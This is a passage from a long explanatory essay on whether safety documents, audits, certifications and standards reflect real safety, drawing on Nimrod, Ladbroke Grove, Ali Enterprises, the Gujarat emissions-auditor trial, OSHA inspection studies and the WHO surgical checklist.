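*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) discusses "enabling devices", documents that allow work to begin. For example, a contract may forbid a builder from starting until the client has received a risk assessment. Handing over the assessment removes the contractual obstacle, whether or not anyone has removed the hazard.

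Suppose a crew has to dig beside a live electric cable. Switching the cable off would be safest, but that would take a week to arrange. The supervisor instead writes a plan that requires warning signs and a lookout. The client approves it and the digging starts. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that writing an assumption down makes it seem more real, and that a plan satisfies people's need to have solved a problem when they haven't. Managers then manage the document. Here, they might ask each month whether the plan is up to date and stop asking about the cable.

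Here the plan increased the danger, because the crew could not have dug there without it. The Nimrod project team's "Tolerable" rating had a similar effect, because it let the team finish the safety case while the duct stayed hot. But *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* is a theoretical paper, and it does not show how many plans work this way and how many lead to the cable being switched off.

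### Who gains from a document

Clients can see a report but can't see an accident that didn't happen, which helps to explain the "thud factor" that Haddon-Cave complained of. Documents are also easy to outsource, because someone can write one at a desk without seeing the equipment. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that even companies' own safety managers wrote documents without consulting the workers.

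Clients and their auditors add to the demand. Another contractor in the same study dealt with four or five external auditors a year. The auditors disagreed about what a safety system should contain, so the company kept rewriting its system to satisfy the next one.

Documents also protect people from blame. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, wrote in the magazine HindSight (2017) that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28% were out of date, and staff, including the documents' authors, had opened nearly 19% (about 400) fewer than five times. Horsley thought that organisations often write such policies for outside agencies, and that after an incident they can say "yes, we had a policy for that".

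The same protection can work against the worker. Many construction and mining companies ask workers to fill in a short risk card, often called a "Take 5", before starting a job. Havinga, Shire and Rae studied these cards and identified their purposes, which Dunham lists in *Failing to check the box*: to plan the work, to make workers more careful, to teach them about hazards, to collect information, and to show that the company took due care. If a worker ticks every box without looking around, the card fails the first four purposes but still gives the company its proof of due care. Dunham warns that in British Columbia an incomplete card makes it easy to blame an injured worker.

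A manager therefore often has a rational reason to keep a useless form. Abolishing it would save each worker a few minutes a day, but few people would thank the manager for that. If someone were then hurt, an investigator might ask why the form had been removed. These incentives explain why paperwork survives even when nobody believes in it, but they explain sincere trust less well. The people responsible for the Nimrod sincerely believed that it was "safe anyway".

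### Looking for proof of safety

Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, offers one explanation for sincere trust. Sandman (2018) wrote that every precaution also signals to people that they are safer than before, and that it sometimes increases their feeling of safety more than their actual safety.

Another reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe starts with that conclusion, and will naturally look for test results, standards and past successes that support it.

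A calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that safe systems pass every test and that unsafe ones pass each test half the time, independently of the others. An analyst starts out 80% confident. If the analyst chooses one test in advance and the system passes, confidence should rise to about 89%. Now suppose that the analyst runs five tests and reports one that the system passed. The chance that an unsafe system passes at least one of the five is:

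1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 0.97

A reader who knew how the analyst had chosen the result should be about 80.5% confident, barely more than before. If the analyst had instead reported that the system passed all five tests, the reader should be about 99% confident. The analyst may honestly think that something was wrong with the tests the system failed.

TEPCO's handling of the sand deposits looks a little like this, since the company gave more weight to the boreholes without deposits than to those with them. But TEPCO also had a financial reason to wait, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

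Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study biases in safety management, think organisations have to work continuously to override the tendency to seek confirmation. One way is to ask a team to find out how an aircraft could kill its crew, rather than to show that it is safe, so that finding a hazard counts as a success instead of a setback. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case" for this reason, and the American engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. A sceptical reviewer can also correct the bias, but only by reading the report.

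### How good is the evidence?

Some of the harshest criticism of safety research comes from people who developed these ideas. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that their field produces many theories but hardly tests them. Systematic reviews keep finding a large literature on each theory but only a few weak studies of whether anything based on it works. The manifesto calls accidents "the most interesting and least useful" things to study, because they are rare and complicated, researchers see them only through what investigators chose to record, and each one can be made to fit several theories.

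Accident investigations also lack a comparison group. Almost every company in a regulated industry has shelves of safety documents, so investigators will find them after almost every accident. Dekker and Pitzer make a similar point about rule-breaking, which accident reports usually mention but which also occurs when no accident follows. Showing that documents displace analysis would require comparing companies that rely heavily on documents with similar companies that do not.

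Interviews have other weaknesses. Lim and colleagues asked people about clutter, which made them likely to report it, and contractors have an interest in fewer requirements. Union representatives and regulators made similar complaints, however, which makes the findings more credible. Researchers who watch people at work avoid some of these problems, but Havinga and Rae (2024), in *Pluralist Function Interrogation*, observe that such studies of safety tend either to sympathise with the practitioners or to criticise the practice. Many of the papers also come from overlapping teams around Griffith University in Australia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

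Better data are hard to get. Provan and Rae remarked on their podcast that people do not share safety case data unless they have to.

Lim and colleagues cite *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022), a study of Take 5 cards, for the view that written risk assessments of this kind may be clutter when companies use them badly. Dekker and Pitzer report Hallowell and Gambatese's comparison of how much various safety measures achieve. Written safety policies, record-keeping and emergency planning ranked near the bottom, and support from senior managers and employee involvement ranked near the top. This fits the suspicion of paperwork, but incident investigations also ranked low, and job hazard analyses ranked only about halfway up, level with safety meetings.

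## Do auditors and certifiers catch the problem?

Companies and regulators rely on auditors and certifiers to notice when a safety document no longer matches the system it describes. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal outside Paddington station in London and hit an express at Ladbroke Grove junction. The crash killed 31 people, according to a UK government summary of the public inquiry. British railway companies had to have safety cases by then, and auditors checked whether the companies followed them. Witnesses told Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, that the auditors followed paper trails and seldom considered whether the safety case itself was adequate.

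Drivers had passed the signal at red eight times in the previous six years. An auditor following a paper trail could have confirmed that somebody had recorded each incident on the right form, but somebody had to look at the signal from a driver's seat to find out why drivers kept missing it.

The witnesses were describing their own industry from memory, and nobody had counted how many audits went beyond the paperwork. But their complaint points to a confusion in most arguments about auditing, which arises because people use "audit" for at least three different jobs.

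### Three questions for an auditor

A client can ask an auditor whether people followed the prescribed steps, whether those were the right steps, or whether the system is safe, and each question needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | At the Ladbroke Grove signal |
|---|---|---|
| Were the steps followed? | Records, interviews, watching people work | Did staff report every train that passed the signal at red? |
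| Were they the right steps? | Hazard analysis, accident history, data on whether the measures work | Would reporting and retraining stop drivers from missing it? |
| Is the system safe? | Tests, measurements and failure data, with an argument connecting them to the claim | Can a driver see the signal in time, and what happens if the driver doesn't? |

Process evidence can establish whether people followed the steps, but it provides little evidence of whether the steps were right, since staff can carry out a useless procedure perfectly. Even the right steps leave some risk, so whoever judges the system safe also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

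In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, an interview with Kell, the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson discussed the ventilation plan at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The plan was presented as following good practice from Queensland and New South Wales, and its controls looked sensible. Hutchinson said that in practice it could not do what it was meant to do, although it may have made managers less worried about gas. An auditor might well have approved the plan after comparing it with its Australian models, but would have had a better chance of finding the problem by measuring the air underground.

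Sometimes the evidence is much easier to get. Kell, a former construction executive whose company now sells a system for rewarding safe behaviour, recalled a site where the staff proudly showed him their safety folders. Through the window he could see a deck with no handrail along its open edge, even though falls are among the main causes of death in construction.

Auditors keep to the paperwork partly because checking it is cheaper and easier to defend than judging the engineering, as in the Nimrod safety case. The client may also have paid only for a check that the required steps were followed. In that case the auditor has done the job properly, and the mistake comes later, when somebody reads the result as a judgment that the system is safe, which the auditor never considered.

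Bjelle and Sydnes's *Auditing Industrial Safety Management* compared how companies in Norway managed safety with how external auditors examined it. The companies relied largely on workers' experience and wrote little down, while the auditors concentrated on formal documents and gathered most of their evidence from higher levels of management. A mismatch like this can lead an auditor to criticise a crew that works safely with little paperwork, or to pass a company whose documents are better than its practice. But the study doesn't show that the companies were safe. Experience can be wrong too, as it was about the Nimrod, and a company that writes nothing down is hard to check.

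### What auditors ask companies to change

What auditors tell companies to fix is one indication of what they look for. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that followed safety audits. The actions mostly repaired documents and management systems and seldom dealt directly with physical hazards. In the subtitle, the researchers describe audits as providing comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems.

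The design uses the auditors' own output instead of anyone's opinion of it, so it is well suited to showing what audits produce but less suited to showing what they achieved. Correcting a lifting procedure is a change to a document, but it may stop a crane driver from overloading a crane. A list of corrective actions also can't show what the auditors missed. If a site had no serious physical hazards left to find, even a good auditor would find only paperwork problems. Somebody has to inspect the same site independently to tell a thorough audit of a safe site from a superficial audit of a dangerous one.

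The same three researchers approached the problem from the other end. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 reports on major accidents and collected the investigators' counterfactuals, meaning statements about what an audit could have done but did not. An investigator might write, for example, that an audit should have picked up a worn valve. From these statements the researchers worked out what investigators expect of an audit, and sorted the disappointments into nine types of failure in four groups:

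- Auditors saw a threat but misjudged how serious it was.
- The audit did not lead to timely action on a known problem, which went on getting worse.
- People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- Auditors gave too little attention to critical hazards. They concentrated on paperwork, or the audit "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the company's performance.

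Silent failure is probably the most dangerous of these, because praise gives a company a reason to stop looking, whereas a company that hasn't been audited knows that nobody has checked. The *Dali*'s inspectors made a similar misjudgment when they photographed the flushing pump without commenting on it.

In the second group, the auditor may have done nothing wrong. On Piper Alpha, the 1983 fire protection audit recommended that the company stop leaving the pumps on manual, but the company continued to do so. Allford (2014), in *The Process Safety Audit*, notes that many regulatory regimes for major accident hazards require audits by law. But an audit protects nobody if the company ignores its findings, and a company with many overdue findings may improve safety more by acting on them than by hiring a better auditor.

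Hutchinson and colleagues could not measure how often audits fail, because every case in the sample ended in a major accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors visit 1,000 plants, 100 of which have a fault that will eventually cause a disaster. If the auditors find 90 of the faults and the owners repair them, the other 10 plants will have accidents, and investigators will correctly report that each had passed its audit. If the auditors find only 10 of the faults, there will be 90 accidents, but each report will still describe a plant that had passed its audit. A researcher who reads only accident reports therefore cannot tell whether audits catch 90% of faults or 10%.

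The investigators also knew which fault had mattered. An auditor who arrives two years earlier sees hundreds of possible problems, and it is easy to say afterwards that this one deserved more attention. The study does establish a list of ways audits can fail, and anyone commissioning an audit can use it to decide what to ask beforehand.

Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) give an earlier, partly overlapping list in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*: lack of worker participation, paperwork produced for the sake of the audit, pursuit of a good score as an end in itself, confusion about the audit's criteria, and auditors who lack independence and skill. They conclude that auditing safety management systems has become a ritual, much as Power had argued about auditing in general, and that preparing for audits distracts organisations from making workplaces safer.

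Their last category combines two problems that need different remedies. An auditor who lacks skill needs training or better instruments, but neither will help with an auditor who understands the problem and has a reason not to report it.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because exits were locked and the windows had iron bars. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. The New York Times reported soon after the fire that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages.

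RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate but relied on a Pakistani subcontractor for the audit, and it was the subcontractor's inspectors who visited the factory. A foreign buyer who trusted the certificate was therefore trusting RINA's judgement of the subcontractor's assessment of the building. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case had a similar weakness, since it gave the document authority although QinetiQ had not examined the matter for itself.

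SA8000 requires a safe workplace, and a factory whose workers cannot escape from a fire does not meet that requirement on any reading, so the standard had no gap here. The auditors would have had enough reason to refuse the certificate if they had correctly answered the simplest of the three questions, whether the factory met the stated requirements. They did not need to ask whether the prescribed steps were the right ones, or to imagine an unusual accident.

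In 2020 a court in Karachi convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately as part of an extortion attempt. No auditor could have predicted the attack, which is a fair point in the factory's defence, but an auditor did not need to predict it to see that people could not escape a fire there.

The factory may have passed because its managers prepared it for the visit. Hutchinson told Kell that the auditors in his research spoke at length about such behaviour, which he compared to theatre put on for the day. Some said they had to accept evidence that technically met the requirement even though they knew something was not quite right. Managers can unlock a door for an afternoon, but bars on a window are much harder to hide. The inspectors may have lacked the training to recognise a fire trap, or they may have had a reason to overlook it. Under SA8000, a factory hires and pays its own certifier,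 and a certifier who refuses too many certificates may lose customers.

Evidence from one disaster cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing audits in which the auditors were equally skilled but had different incentives to be honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Such a comparison exists for pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant ordinarily chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, conducted with the regulator, that covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat.

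The researchers divided the plants at random. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the trial changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
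4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had independent readings from plants under the usual arrangement. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, but the independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

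These figures allow an estimate of how much a clean audit report was worth. Out of 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 59 did not. The auditors passed 93. Even if all seven plants that they failed really were over the limit, the share of passing plants that complied was at most:

41/93 ≈ 44%

Someone who knew only that a plant belonged to this group should have been 41% confident that it met the limit. A favourable audit report should have raised that confidence to 44% at most. The compliance file in the first section was nearly as uninformative, but its numbers were invented.

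Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to the 52 or more false passes in the example, about 10 would remain, and a plant that passed would have roughly an 80% chance of being compliant (41 out of 51). The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The improvement was modest, but the trial changed only the auditors' situation, and the plants cut pollution because they expected truthful reports.

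Two findings from the trial indicate that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, explain the misreporting. First, many auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and the same auditor, with the same training, reported more truthfully about plants in the new arrangement than about those in the old one. Second, the false readings tended to fall just under the legal limit. An incompetent auditor with a badly adjusted instrument would get some readings too high and others too low, with no tendency to land there. This pattern suggests that the auditors knew the limit and reported what the customer wanted.

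Lack of skill was therefore not the main obstacle in Gujarat, and training would probably have achieved little. The evidence does not show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The fixed fee was also higher than plants normally paid, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. A regulator who copied only the central fund could not count on the same result.

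The experiment was possible because the law named the pollutants and set the limits, and because a second person could measure the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable number. Safety often has neither clear requirements nor repeatable measurements. An emissions audit checks product evidence against a fixed requirement, which is close to what the SA8000 inspectors should have done with the exits in Karachi, so better incentives might well have helped there.

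Gujarat's audit reforms would have helped much less with hazards nobody had listed. If an honest auditor, paid from a central fund, had checked whether TEPCO applied the JSCE method correctly, the auditor would have reported that it did. A second honest auditor would have agreed, because the missing earthquake was not in the method. The nearest equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurement would be a second team that searches for hazards without seeing the first team's list, so that a regulator could compare the two lists. This costs about as much as the original analysis, and two teams with the same training may overlook the same hazard.

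The question of who chooses and pays the auditor also arises for AI developers, and there is even less agreement on what their auditors should measure. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to be accurate because the staff who repeated their measurements could show that a reading was wrong. Where nobody can do that, an auditor who depends on the client can give a favourable opinion with little risk of being contradicted until there is an accident.

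## How much safety does following a standard bring?

In Gujarat, the emission limit did some good once auditors reported truthfully. Lists of accidents at compliant organisations leave out benefits like this.

### What standards offer

Standards let people learn from accidents they never saw. *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022), a medical editorial, traces checklists to the analysis of a series of air accidents in the 1970s. A surgical team that counts its sponges at the end of an operation benefits from the mistakes of earlier teams, even if none of its members has ever known a sponge to be left inside a patient. A team relying only on its own hazard analysis would have to think of that danger itself, and even capable people overlook dangers. If the critics of the Nimrod Review are right, a design standard from the 1960s already covered the hot duct that the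 safety case misjudged more than three decades later.

A standard also sets a minimum for organisations that could not work one out for themselves. A small factory may employ nobody who can do a hazard analysis, but its manager can understand a rule that exits must stay unlocked. If the law only required sensible control of risks, the manager might keep the exits locked.

A standard makes neglect easier to see. After AASHTO published its method for calculating the risk of ships hitting bridges, for example, the NTSB could point to bridge owners who had no current calculation. An employee who objects to a dangerous shortcut also has a stronger case if they can cite a rule.

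### Why accident lists mislead

Suppose that a country has 1,000 chemical plants, and that 900 of them comply with the safety standard. These invented figures show what happens over ten years:

| | Major accident | No major accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant plants | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Non-compliant plants | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 2% of the compliant plants had an accident, compared with 10% of the others. If compliance explains the whole difference, the 900 compliant plants would otherwise have had 90 accidents instead of 18, so the standard prevented 72. Someone who studied only the 28 accidents that happened might still decide that the standard was useless, because 18 of them, or 64%, were at compliant plants and there are no inquiries into prevented accidents.

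A book about accidents at compliant plants would be even more misleading, because it would also leave out the 10 accidents at plants that broke the rules. Nimrod, Fukushima and the 737 MAX show how a disaster can happen despite largely complete paperwork, but they don't show how often this happens or how many disasters the same rules prevented.

The table would not prove that the standard works, either. Well-run companies may be more likely to comply and also more careful in ways the standard does not mention, in which case they would have fewer accidents even if the standard did nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where how closely a company follows the standard depends on something other than how well it is run.

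### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year, so an ordinary inspection can appear to have caused an improvement that would have happened without it.

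*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that had been eligible but not chosen, matched by industry, region and size. The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator, because an inspector often makes a company keep better logs, which raises the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace is no more dangerous.

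Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years, and very roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over that time. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' survival, but a fall or rise in sales of more than 8% would also fit their data.

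Levine argued that the result is also evidence about the rules, because enforcing expensive and pointless rules would have raised costs without reducing injuries. This argument is reasonable, but the inspectors may also have helped by giving advice or by making managers think about safety.

The study is a little weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers did not know exactly which firms had been in the draw, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. A review by the U.S. Department of Labor therefore classified the design as non-experimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect "moderate".

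The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with properly random selection. Many local offices of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could not inspect every workplace on their list of high-injury workplaces, so software picked some at random. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. Those picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

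That comparison understates what an inspection achieves, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked and visited about a quarter of those not picked within the next three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) adjusted for this in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

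Other studies have found less evidence that inspections reduce injuries. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) examined the same federal programme and found an improvement in one measure of injuries, for one year. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect, though it warned that this did not rule out a benefit. Inspections probably reduce injuries by somewhere between a few per cent and 10 per cent.

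Even the low estimate may justify the cost of an inspection. Without the adjustment, Arnold Ventures estimated that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, and Johnson and colleagues estimated that a serious injury costs society about $53,500. Together, these estimates imply that an inspection would save society about $43,000. Each inspection cost OSHA $3,400, although employers also had to pay for any repairs.

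The visit itself seems to matter. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for OSHA's list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in injuries between the two sides of the cutoff. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, so many managers may not have known that a visit was more likely. When inspectors came, they walked through the building looking for hazards and then discussed their findings with the managers, which is much closer to a hazard search than a paperwork check would be.

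### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the team discusses what might go wrong, and someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needles, sponges and instruments are accounted for.

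Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded patient outcomes before and after each hospital introduced it. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. In July 2010 Ontario began to publish how often each hospital used it, a step that Healthy Debate (2015) described as essentially making the checklist compulsory. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

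| | Eight cities | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Evidence that teams used the checklist | All six measured safety steps done for 34.2% of patients, then 56.7% | Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations, later at least 98% |

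Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance but improved little, whereas the eight pilot hospitals improved greatly while still missing at least one of the six steps for 43% of patients. But the last row of the table compares two different measures. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether specific steps took place, such as giving the antibiotic on time. Ontario's hospitals counted operations in which the team had completed a checklist, usually as reported by a designated coordinator.

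One explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. Staff also knew that researchers were studying them and may have taken more care. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, which counts against the observer's presence as the cause, but staff knew about the study either way.

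At one of the eight hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six steps barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%. The measured steps therefore cannot explain the drop. The new team briefings might, since every hospital had to introduce them and the researchers could not measure how well they went. Extra effort during the study, or chance, might also explain it.

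Another possibility is that Ontario had less room to improve. About 61% of the operations there were on day patients, and a fifth were on eyes. In the eight-city study, the largest gain came at a hospital in a poorer country that had been missing basic steps. The share of its patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, sponge counts rose from zero to 92.4%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. There, a minimum standard helped an organisation that needed one. However, a low starting risk cannot fully explain Ontario's result, because the change in deaths among its emergency patients, from 4.51% before the checklist to 4.12% afterwards, was not significant either.

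Ontario's teams may also have ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. A nurse can complete the form while the surgeon ignores the conversation it is supposed to prompt. A medical news site covered an editorial about the study by Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province had not required team training, although most hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, a hospital audit, notes that the most common obstacle in earlier studies was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors.

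The Ontario result is also less negative than "no significant change" sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out a halving of deaths but not a worthwhile benefit. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, the number of deaths avoided in the three months after adoption was:

106,370 × 0.0006 ≈ 64

### Does it matter how fully teams use the checklist?

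If box-ticking explains the Ontario result, patients should do better when teams complete the whole checklist. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. When teams completed all of it, patients' odds of death were 77% lower than in the period before the checklist. The odds were no lower when teams completed only part of it, and 57% higher when they completed none of it.

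The last figure casts doubt on this apparently strong support, because leaving a form blank is unlikely to make surgery more dangerous than it was before the form existed. More likely, teams skipped the checklist when they were rushing to save a dying patient. The patients with complete checklists would then have been healthier to begin with, and Urbach and colleagues thought this sort of selection probably explained much of the pattern.

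Later studies have similar problems. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, a Brazilian study, linked use of an adapted checklist to 62% fewer deaths. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, also linked checklist use to fewer deaths, but facilities that use checklists may be better in other ways.

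Scotland provides a better comparison. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, describes a study of all acute hospital admissions there between 2000 and 2014. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms with the introduction of the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may have contributed.

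*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist brought benefits in some places but not in others. In a 2019 debate in the BMJ, Haynes and Gawande, two of the researchers behind the eight-city study, defended the checklist. Their opponents thought it had benefits but wanted them described more modestly. The evidence is consistent with the view that the checklist helps most where teams had been skipping basic steps and now perform them, and that it rarely halves deaths.

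### Certified safety management systems

The checklist covers what a team does to a patient, while a management system standard such as OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, specifies what procedures a company should have for managing safety. Because the standard requires processes and not results, it should be especially easy to satisfy on paper.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer than comparable ones, but this was partly because workplaces that were already safer had sought certification.

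Levine described an extreme form of this selection problem, using an OSHA scheme that recognises employers with good safety programmes. To join, a firm must have an injury rate below its industry's average. If 100 firms with average rates adopted the scheme's methods, and the methods did nothing, some firms would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only they could join. The members would therefore have low injury rates that had fallen since they adopted the methods.

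Viswanathan and colleagues tried to remove the selection effect by matching each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their injuries changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. An earlier study of 211 American manufacturers, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found that safety improved after certification.

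These results count against the view that such certificates are only paper. But matching can account only for differences that researchers can see. A company that appoints a determined new safety director may seek a certificate and replace its worst machines in the same year, and the certificate will then seem to have prevented injuries that the new machines prevented. Employers also report their own injuries for the official figures, and a certified employer may report fewer to protect its certificate. The California researchers avoided most of that problem by using compensation claims.

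The selection problem matters more for some decisions than for others. A certificate is useful evidence for a buyer choosing the safer of two suppliers, even if certification merely attracts companies that were already careful. The 20% estimate is less reliable for a manager deciding whether to spend money on certification, who needs to know whether it will prevent injuries.

### When compliance predicts safety

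Compliance is most reliable as a guide to safety when the standard's writers knew the hazard well and had seen the remedy work. Wound infections are common enough for doctors to test a precaution against them. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut infections by 33% to 88%. A hospital that follows that item on the checklist has good reason to expect fewer infections. Nobody could test the JSCE's map of earthquake sources in the same way, because great earthquakes are too rare.

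For a safeguard to keep working, the technology also has to stay much the same. An antibiotic that prevented infections last year will usually do so this year, but the Key Bridge's fender protected the bridge less as ships grew.

People must also perform the steps, and a completed form is weak evidence that they did. A hospital could learn more by sending someone to watch a sample of operations and note whether the surgeon stops and listens.

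The studies of inspections and certificates measured mostly ordinary injuries, which are frequent enough to compare statistically. An explosion that occurs once in several decades would hardly affect their results. The 20% estimate for OHSAS 18001 is therefore a reason to expect fewer cuts and falls at a certified refinery, but it is little evidence of a lower risk of explosion.

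## Does requiring a safety argument prevent box-ticking?

Refinery explosions are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them, and their possible causes differ from one refinery to another. Britain came to require safety cases for hazards like these. An operator has to find out what could go wrong at its own plant and argue that the risk is low enough. Supporters hoped that nobody could copy such an argument from a rule book.

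### From Robens to Cullen

In 1970 the British government appointed Lord Robens to lead a committee on safety regulation, and its work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the Act covered an employer's whole undertaking, including the risks to people outside the workplace. It did not require safety cases, but nuclear engineers had been writing them since the 1950s, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) note in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. A 1965 Act had also made them part of nuclear licensing. Once the law set goals instead of specific measures, other dangerous industries needed a way to show that they had met those goals, and many adopted safety cases.

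Offshore oil companies had to write safety cases from 1992, after Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. Cullen thought safety had to be "organized by those who are directly affected by the implications of failure". In his view, an operator used a safety case to show itself that its activities were safe, and then kept discussing it with the regulator for as long as the activities continued.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists five questions that a safety case should answer:

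1. What is the system, and where will people use it?
2. What could go wrong?
3. How bad could it be, and what are the main threats?
4. What have people done about it, and what more could they do?
5. What if it happens anyway?

A company that has to answer these questions may discover things that a prescriptive rule gives it no reason to consider. On Piper Alpha, the rule about spraying the whole deck gave Occidental no reason to ask what would happen if the pumps were on manual and nobody could reach them, but the fifth question might have. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, still leaves the format of a safety case to the operator. According to its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the main purpose of a safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to manage the plant safely.

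### Seven traps

Cullen soon saw that requiring safety cases did not prevent box-ticking. When he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, he found that railway companies wrote their safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, included too much detail and relied heavily on outside experts. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that it was "completely ineffective" to have consultants produce a safety case. Some senior executives said they had been surprised by how much their own employees could contribute. Haddon-Cave recounted this evidence in his 2017 speech.

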